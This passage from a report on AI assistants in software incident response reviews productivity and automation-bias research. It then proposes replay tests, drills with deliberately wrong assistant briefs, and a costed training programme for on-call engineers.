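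METR (2026) ran a second experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025, and did not find the earlier slowdown. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but AI may have made no difference in either group. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

People's impressions of how much AI helps them may well still differ from measurements, even if AI no longer slows them down. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier results.

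Responders have little evidence for judging whether an assistant sped up their diagnosis, because nobody sees how the same outage would have gone without it. They may be better or worse than programmers at judging their own speed, since diagnosing an outage is different from writing code.

### A test that a team can run

In joint activity testing, Morey and colleagues measure how people and AI perform together on a range of difficult cases. They report results separately for cases where the AI does well, is mediocre or fails. They say every test they have run exposed significant weaknesses, although each AI tool had looked impressive by itself. The method is slow and expensive, and it requires expertise. They are developing software to make it easier, so they have an interest in the method's success, but their reasoning for it doesn't depend on that.

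An engineering team can run a smaller version with replays of its own past incidents. Suppose it has eight responders and can prepare twelve incidents. It should pick incidents that have a well-established cause and surviving telemetry, and that none of the eight was involved in. The organisers save the telemetry and code as they were during the incident. They also have to hide the original ticket, write-up and eventual repair from the assistant, which might otherwise find the answer there.

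#### Right, vague and wrong briefs

The organisers run the assistant on more incidents than they need and sort its briefs into three classes. A right brief gives the cause or a mitigation that would work. A vague one lists several possibilities or only restates the symptoms. A wrong one points to something that would mislead the responder. The organisers then choose four incidents from each class.

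The assistant's real mistakes are better than invented ones, because they resemble the mistakes responders will meet at work. If there are too few, the organisers can rerun the assistant without one source of data, such as the logs. At least one wrong brief should mislead by leaving something out, as ARGUS did when it had no access to the cloud account.

#### Who gets the assistant

Four of the responders work on incidents 1 to 6 with the assistant and 7 to 12 without it. The other four do the opposite, so every incident gets four attempts with the assistant and four without, and nobody sees the same incident twice. Each half contains two incidents of each class. Some responders should start with the assistant and others without, in case people improve with practice. The team should include senior and junior engineers, since Morey and colleagues report that neither experience nor familiarity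 with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

Everyone with the assistant gets the same opening brief for a given incident but can ask the live assistant further questions. This makes the attempts less uniform, but a good question may be how a responder discovers the mistake. At 25 minutes per attempt, the test takes five hours per person and 40 engineer-hours in total.

Responders should know that the assistant can be wrong, as they do at work, but not how often it is wrong in the test. One in three briefs in the test is wrong, which may be far more than usual, and responders who notice will become more suspicious than they are at work. Spreading the twelve incidents over a couple of months, among other drills, makes them less likely to notice.

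#### What to record

In every attempt, with or without the assistant, the organisers should record:

- the responder's leading explanation, written down every five minutes
- the time to a mitigation that would have worked
- any action that would have made the outage worse
- the responder's guess at how much time the assistant saved or cost, if they had it

When the brief is wrong, evaluators should also record when the responder first saw evidence against it and when they abandoned it. The time between the two is the recovery time. If the responder never saw the evidence, a better graph or a wider search may help. If they saw it but explained it away, they need help revising their explanation.

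*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, uses a simpler measure. People identify something, see the AI's suggestion and answer again. Following a wrong suggestion counts as automation bias. This is easy to score, but it misses errors people make because the AI didn't report something. Asking people to answer before they see the advice could also change how they use it. Writing notes every five minutes could have a similar but smaller effect, so the people without the assistant should write them too.

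Disagreeing with the assistant should take as much work in the test as it does in an outage. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were less likely to correct a mistake when the correction took extra effort. Responders in the test should therefore have to run their own queries, because a test in which they only click "accept" or "reject" would probably make the team look better at catching errors than it is.

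The organisers also need a standard of success that the responders can't see. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing insecure code, ran hidden tests on the final submissions. Some participants had noticed that they could pass the visible tests by changing a single line. Restarting a service to clear an alert for ten minutes is a similar shortcut in an outage, and a replay should count it as a failure if the fault would have come back.

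#### Reading the results

These invented results show why the three classes need separate reporting:

| Opening brief | Minutes without the assistant | Minutes with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 14 | 8 | 6 faster |
| Vague | 15 | 16 | 1 slower |
| Wrong | 13 | 22 | 9 slower |

Across the whole test, responders took an average of 1.3 minutes longer per incident with the assistant. But a third of the test briefs were deliberately wrong. If the team's records show that the assistant is right in 70% of live incidents, vague in 20% and wrong in 10%, the same results imply that it saves an average of about 3 minutes per incident. If it is right in only half and wrong in 30%, it saves almost no time. The team can make a separate estimate for unfamiliar incidents, where the assistant's briefs are probably wrong more often.

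If a responder hasn't found a working mitigation after 25 minutes, the organisers know only that finding one would have taken longer. They should report the number of such attempts next to the averages, because counting each one as 25 minutes makes the harm look smaller than it was.

If the test exposes a recurring error like the lost-cache one, a note about it is worth adding to the assistant's instructions. But Morey and colleagues warn against relying on such patches, since no test finds every failure and a patch can create new ones. The next test should therefore check whether responders recover from mistakes they haven't seen before.

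### What a small test can show

With eight responders and twelve incidents, each class has 16 attempts with the assistant and 16 without. Suppose that in the wrong-brief class, 12 of the unassisted attempts succeed but only 6 of the assisted ones do. The success rate is half as high with the assistant, but a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time even if the assistant had no effect. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests because the same people and incidents appear repeatedly, so the attempts aren't independent.

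In the pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?*, eight PhD students took an average of 13.8 minutes per repair with AI and 15.6 without it, and 50% of the repairs passed the functional tests with AI, compared with 56% without it. With only eight people, differences this small can't show whether AI made them faster or less accurate. The pilot was still useful for finding faults in the experiment, such as a time limit that was too short.

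Seeing no harmful actions in a small trial is also weak evidence of safety. If none of 16 assisted attempts ends in one, the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

A small test is much better at finding specific weaknesses. If all four people with the assistant follow the same wrong brief and all four without it find the cause, the organisers can read the notes to see where the two groups' diagnoses diverged. The result could still be due to chance, especially since twelve incidents give twelve opportunities for a striking result, so the team should repeat that incident with new people. But the team doesn't need a precise failure rate to fix a brief that omits which systems the assistant couldn't reach.

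To estimate the average effect, a company needs many more incidents than it can replay, so it could randomise live ones. For low-severity alerts, a program could randomly show the assistant's brief immediately or hold it back for ten minutes, with a button that lets the engineer open it at any time. The program should choose only after the alert goes off, and the analysis should group every alert by what the program chose, even if the engineer pressed the button. Otherwise, engineers could keep the hardest incidents out of the comparison, as METR's developers did with their tasks. With 200 alerts in each group, the company could estimate the difference in the share resolved within 15 minutes, give or take about 10 percentage points. This would cover only minor incidents, so the company would still need replays to find out what happens in a major outage when the assistant is wrong.

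## What training can and cannot fix

A team whose replays show responders following wrong briefs will probably think of training first. It may also need training, though the replays don't reveal this, because an assistant that handles the easy incidents takes away the work that taught engineers to handle the hard ones.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. These are the hardest parts of the old job, and the operator now gets little practice at them.

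An experienced operator changes a setting with a few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. An experienced operator who has only watched the machine for a long time may have become a beginner again. When they take over, they can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. People also learn by acting and seeing what happens, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without exercises. In 1983, plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and the next generation would not have that experience.

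Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing, and some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who must take over immediately from a failed machine has to act on very little information. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Engineers can quickly lose most of their practice when an assistant takes over routine incidents. Suppose eight engineers share 200 incidents a year, 180 routine and 20 hard, so each handles 25. If an assistant resolves 90% of the routine ones by itself, 38 incidents remain, fewer than five per engineer, and the share that are hard rises from a tenth to more than half.

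### The same argument about AI assistants

J. Paul Reed, who manages incidents at the financial company Chime, brought the argument to reliability engineers in a March 2026 talk, *The Ironies of AI²*. In a discussion reported in InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, people from Chime, the simulation company Uptime Labs and the incident-software vendor Rootly add that engineers may join an incident only after the assistant has done the first part of the investigation. The engineers then lack context as well as practice, but still have to answer for the decisions.

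Sylvain Kalache, who works at Rootly, predicts in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (2026) that average resolution times will fall while complex incidents take much longer. Kalache offers no incident data to support the prediction, and Rootly, which partners with Uptime Labs to provide simulations, would benefit if readers believed it.

Palcuie has no such product to sell, and he worries about both senior and junior engineers. Senior engineers are good at incidents because they have learned from painful ones, and an engineer who approves Claude's rollback and sees it work may learn nothing. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they would have practised on, and they may misjudge how to respond when the model can't fix a fault.

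Palcuie hopes that an assistant will take over the obvious rollbacks, so that engineers have time to redesign systems to prevent whole classes of failure. But Palcuie also sees why this might not happen: engineers who get paged at night have a strong reason to fix whatever keeps waking them, and they lose that reason if the assistant deals with the page. Managers would then have to set aside the saved hours for prevention.

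Assistants can also help newcomers. During one incident, programs at Anthropic kept crashing, and Palcuie was reading the logs by hand. A colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training pointed Claude at the same logs. Claude found the file, the line and the failed check before Palcuie had read two pages. The story doesn't show whether the newcomer could later find such a crash without Claude. Microsoft's trials with IT administrators don't show this kind of learning either, because they scored people while the assistant was available.

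Kalache recommends that newcomers ask the assistant which signals it examined and why, but considers this no substitute for practice, just as nobody learns tennis by watching Serena Williams. Bainbridge's account of how people acquire knowledge supports that view.

### What happened to experienced endoscopists

The best-known measurement of skill after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction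 and the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That is about three-quarters of the average gain from using such software, which was 8.1 points across 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

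The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so it is unclear how much harm the missed growths would have done. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that a before-and-after comparison over a few months could also reflect the season, other trends or a different mix of patients. Its search found no other direct study of skill retention. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since published a prospective trial of both learning and deskilling in endoscopists with different levels of experience.

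Three months seems too short for doctors to forget what they had practised for decades. They may instead have become used to the software's prompts and searched less carefully on days without them. This is a guess, although Budzyń and colleagues also describe an effect on behaviour. If it is right, experienced engineers might recover quickly with a little unaided work, but there would be no reason to expect the same of a newcomer who never learned to search.

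The result applies only loosely to outages, because spotting a growth on a screen is more like noticing an anomaly in a graph than working out which of five services caused it. It is still a reason for engineers to start practicing without AI before they feel out of practice.

### Warnings, orders and a second pair of eyes

Most companies would start by telling engineers to check what the assistant reports. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, tested this and several alternatives for NASA and reported the results in *Automation*. Students at a simplified flight display used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. An automatic aid announced most of these events and told the students which button to press. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were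 always right.

In the first experiment, eighty students worked either with or without an aid, and none had special training. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had it missed 2.44 on average, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. But they did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right. Removing it would have caused more errors than it prevented.

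In the second experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about the two typical errors and how to avoid them: obeying wrong instructions and missing events the aid did not announce. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

| What the students heard beforehand | Wrong instructions obeyed, out of six |
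|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors made a reliable difference, but ordering people to check, the word on the screen and the second person did not. None of these measures reduced missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports the same pattern, but it appears to describe the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation.

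The finding about pairs may surprise teams that rely on a colleague to catch mistakes. Both people in a pair saw the same aid, and the second also had multiplication problems to solve, so neither had the fresh view that helps against fixation. A responder who joins an outage and reads the assistant's brief first is in much the same position.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, sounds more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. Skitka's students still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions after the best briefing, down from 64%. A reduction of a third is worth a few minutes of explanation, but a team shouldn't treat the problem as solved because everyone has heard the explanation.

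### Trainees who had seen the aid fail

People might learn more from experiencing failure than from being warned about it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using a task much closer to diagnosing an outage. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which valves leaked or stuck and sensors broke. An automatic aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by opening readings of tank levels, gas flows and recent trends.

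The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. On a second day, they learned to use the aid and were told that it could fail. During this training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of ten faults for the others. All of them then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid failed to report two faults and misdiagnosed the final fault. The analysis covers 23 students.

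Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched more closely when no alarm was showing. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. Of those who had seen the aid miss faults, 18% failed to notice the first missed fault in time, compared with 80% of the other group.

The false diagnosis misled both groups equally, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who had seen the aid miss faults had learned to be wary when it reported none, but not to question its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which trainees who had met false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. A drill in which the assistant names the wrong cause may therefore do nothing to help responders notice what it leaves out in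 a later outage.

#### More checking does not always mean fewer errors

In this experiment, students who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who fell for it had opened 49%. This difference between people doesn't prove that making someone check more would make them right. About a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair followed the aid even though they had opened every reading they needed to refute its diagnosis.

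A company that measures training by how many graphs responders open could record a success even if those responders still accept wrong diagnoses. It should also count wrong actions. A responder who opens the right graph but misreads it needs help interpreting it, which a reminder to check can't provide.

Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Training should teach engineers which claims to check, such as those that would lead to a risky action. Telling them to verify everything is likely to fail during an outage, since it had no measurable effect even in Skitka's much calmer laboratory.

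#### How long the effect lasts

At the second missed fault in the life-support experiment, the two groups did almost equally well, with 18% and 22% failing to notice it. The trained group had not got worse, but the other group had improved, apparently because meeting one missed fault during the test had helped about as much as the training.

This kind of training is therefore most valuable before the first serious mistake, which in an outage may do the most damage. But the test came on the same day as the training, and Skitka's briefing came just before the task. Neither experiment shows whether people would still be careful a month later, after an assistant had been right thirty times in a row.

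There is even less evidence on whether training reduces fixation. The 39 anaesthesia trainees who faced a blocked breathing tube handled it differently from one another, but that comparison didn't test whether a simulation session makes anyone better at the next case.

### Twenty incident managers in the same outage

It is hard to learn from real outages what good responders do differently, because no two people face the same one. A staged drill can give many people the same realistic simulated incident, with a cause the organisers know. *Incident Groundhog Day* (2024), a conference talk by Hamed Silatani, the head of Uptime Labs, describes an experiment in which 20 incident managers separately faced the same simulated outage at a fictitious online shop.

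If one manager finds a way to restore the shop and another doesn't, the difficulty of the incident can't explain the difference, because both faced the same one. But the comparison covers only one scenario, so a manager who did badly might have done well with a different fault. Luck also matters, since one early guess can lead someone straight to the cause.

Silatani announced findings on what set some managers apart and on expected behaviour that never appeared, but the talk's published abstract doesn't give details of either. For now, trainers can learn more from the detailed comparisons in other fields. They can watch whether responders drop a failed diagnosis, as the successful anaesthesia trainees did, and whether responders question the assistant's requests, as the better technicians did with their expert system.

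Recording a drill lets people examine it more closely than they can examine most real incidents. At the March 2026 workshop *Using Staged World Exercises to Practice Effective Incident Response and Analysis Techniques*, Nash, Butt and colleagues had participants review chat transcripts, videos of responders and analysts' notes from one staged incident. Videos can show what the chat leaves out, such as a responder staring at the decisive graph for a minute and then moving on.

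### A programme for an on-call team

The experiments support four kinds of practice, though nobody has tested them together on outage responders.

#### Work without the assistant

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Some people may welcome the chance. She knew of one plant where managers had to stay overnight to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Each week, an on-call engineer could similarly diagnose one minor alert before opening the assistant's brief. The assistant can still investigate in the background, and the engineer compares the two diagnoses at the end. If the alert turns out to be serious, the engineer opens the brief at once.

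New engineers need more of this than experienced ones. Palcuie spent the first three months at Anthropic on call alone for the system that serves Claude, and describes it as a fast, effective and very stressful way to learn. A team can get much of the benefit with less stress by hiding the brief and having newcomers handle familiar alerts with a senior engineer beside them. Before joining Rootly, Kalache co-founded a software school. When Dropbox complained that the school's graduates were poor at troubleshooting, Kalache added projects in which students had to repair broken systems.

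Handling minor alerts doesn't prepare anyone for a major outage, so the team also needs full drills without the assistant. A simple simulator can teach how a system normally behaves. To learn to recognise faults by how readings change over time, people need a simulation with changing readings rather than a folder of saved graphs. At least one drill should involve another team or an outside supplier. The VOID's *Uptime Labs and the Multi-Party Dilemma (Part I)*, a podcast about a simulated incident, discusses how hard it is to coordinate a response across organisations. Bluesky's mistaken public statement concerned a supplier.

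#### Drills in which the assistant is wrong

The team should first explain the two typical errors, because this reduced wrong actions in Skitka's experiment. In the drills, the assistant should sometimes confidently name the wrong cause and sometimes leave out evidence that matters. The life-support experiments suggest that practice with one kind of failure does not protect against the other. As with the replays, the best drills use real mistakes, such as the lost-cache error.

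The assistant must also be right in a good share of the drills. If every drill contains a trap, people learn to reject whatever the assistant suggests during drills, a habit that is useless at work. Six short drills a year could include three with good briefs from the assistant, two with wrong diagnoses and one with a serious omission, in an order the responders don't know.

Planting mistakes in live incidents would be a bad way to keep people alert. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system when someone artificially raises its failure rate. A planted mistake could also prolong the harm to customers during an outage. After a drill, the organisers should reveal which mistakes they planted so that participants don't misjudge how often the real assistant fails.

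#### Taking over halfway through

A takeover drill starts partway through an outage. The assistant has moved traffic away from one group of servers, restarted another and begun a third action, but the service is still failing. The organisers time how long the responder taking over needs to produce a correct list of the assistant's changes, because every later step depends on that list.

Bainbridge thought operators could gain time by using responses they had practised until they became automatic. In an outage, this might mean freezing all releases or switching to a backup. The team should practise one or two of these actions often enough that a tired engineer can do them without the assistant's help. Once a year, it should run the exercise without the usual sign-in service and chat program, which will also show whether the emergency document works.

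#### Reviewing how people used the advice

Most incident reviews already cover what broke. To cover the assistant's part in the response, reviewers could also ask what the responder believed before reading the brief, which claims they checked and why they chose those, and whether anyone rejected a correct diagnosis and why. The last question is easy to forget, but a team that learns only from cases of misplaced trust may end up ignoring good advice.

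Reviews can also replace some of the learning that newcomers lose. Palcuie used to have less senior engineers write up incidents so that they would understand how the parts of the system interacted, but Claude now drafts most of the text. A newcomer could still resolve the passages Claude marked for a human, then explain the chain of failures to the team without reading from the draft. They would still learn from the incident without the tedious work of collating timelines.

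#### How often, and at what cost

The only established practice schedule here comes from aviation. According to Kalache, US rules require airline captains to complete training or a proficiency check every six months, covering emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. Twice a year is a reasonable starting point for full drills, although there is no evidence that it suits software engineers. The drop among endoscopists appeared within about three months, which is a reason to add shorter practice sessions between drills.

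These estimates assume a team of eight that holds 20 incident reviews a year, with four people in each. The times are also assumed, and a team should replace them with its own.

| Activity | Frequency and length | Engineer-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a minor alert by hand | Weekly, 15 extra minutes for one person | 13 |
| Full drill without the assistant | Twice a year, 90 minutes | 24 |
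| Drill with right and wrong briefs | Twice a year, 90 minutes | 24 |
| Takeover drill | Twice a year, 45 minutes | 12 |
| Extra questions in reviews | 15 minutes in each review | 20 |
| Preparing and running six drills | 10 hours each | 60 |
| Total | | 153 |

That is about 19 hours per engineer, or roughly 1% of a working year. Preparation is the largest item, and a team can reduce it by reusing incidents it has saved for measuring the assistant. It shouldn't train and test the same people on the same incident, because they would remember the answer. A team that has time for only a small part of the programme should start with the weekly alert and the explanation of the two errors, which need almost no preparation.

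### What training leaves unfixed

Training can't prepare people for a specific fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, using faults known to the trainer but not the trainee. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures don't cover a problem. A runbook drill has the same weakness if the runbook always contains the answer.

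The air accident that Kalache uses to argue for simulators also shows their limits. Shortly after take-off, a propeller on TransAsia Airways Flight 235 stopped producing thrust. The plane could have flown on with the other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and the plane crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Engine failure at take-off is a standard simulator exercise for airline pilots. Practice makes such a mistake less likely but can't guarantee a correct diagnosis under pressure.

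Improving the assistant may also prevent more errors than training its users. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong diagnosis in 10 of 100 incidents, and engineers follow wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did. They would act on about 6.4 wrong diagnoses without the explanation of typical errors, and 4.3 with it. If a better assistant made only five mistakes, untrained engineers would act on 3.2 and trained engineers on 2.2. The students' button-pressing task is a poor guide to the exact rates among engineers, who might also trust a more accurate assistant more. But preventing a wrong diagnosis protects even tired engineers from being misled by it.

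In the table below, the ratings and the proposed alternatives are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Failure | Does training help? | Strength of the evidence | What would probably do more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a wrong diagnosis | Partly. Explaining typical errors cut them by a third, while orders to check did not help reliably. | Moderate for an immediate effect in students, none for a lasting one | A brief that gives the best case for each rival explanation and a query to separate them |
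| Missing what the assistant leaves out | Only experience of such omissions helped. | Weak: one small experiment, tested the same day | Alerts that work without the assistant, and a list of systems it couldn't reach |
| Losing skill through lack of practice | Probably, if people work unaided regularly. | Weak: one observational study suggests a loss, and none here tests the remedy | A rota that reserves some routine alerts for people, especially newcomers |
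| Fixation | Possibly, through practice at dropping a failed diagnosis. | Weak: observed differences between people, with no test of training | A newcomer who sees the symptoms before hearing the team's theory |
| Approving a dangerous action without reading it | Probably little. | Indirect: reminders to verify failed in the laboratory, and refusals fell as requests mounted up | Narrow permissions, automatic checks and one approval for the whole mitigation |
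| Working from outdated information | Probably, if people who respond together also train together. | Weak: observation of shuttle controllers, without a comparison group | Short updates that expire, with one person assigned to answer them |
| Taking over too slowly | Probably, for actions that people can rehearse. | Reasoning from industrial control, untested in outages | A pause button and an automatic log of every change the assistant made |
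| Not understanding another team's system | Only for the parts that the training covers. | Observations from a small number of incidents | A quick way to reach the system's owners, and telemetry that shows who sent each request |
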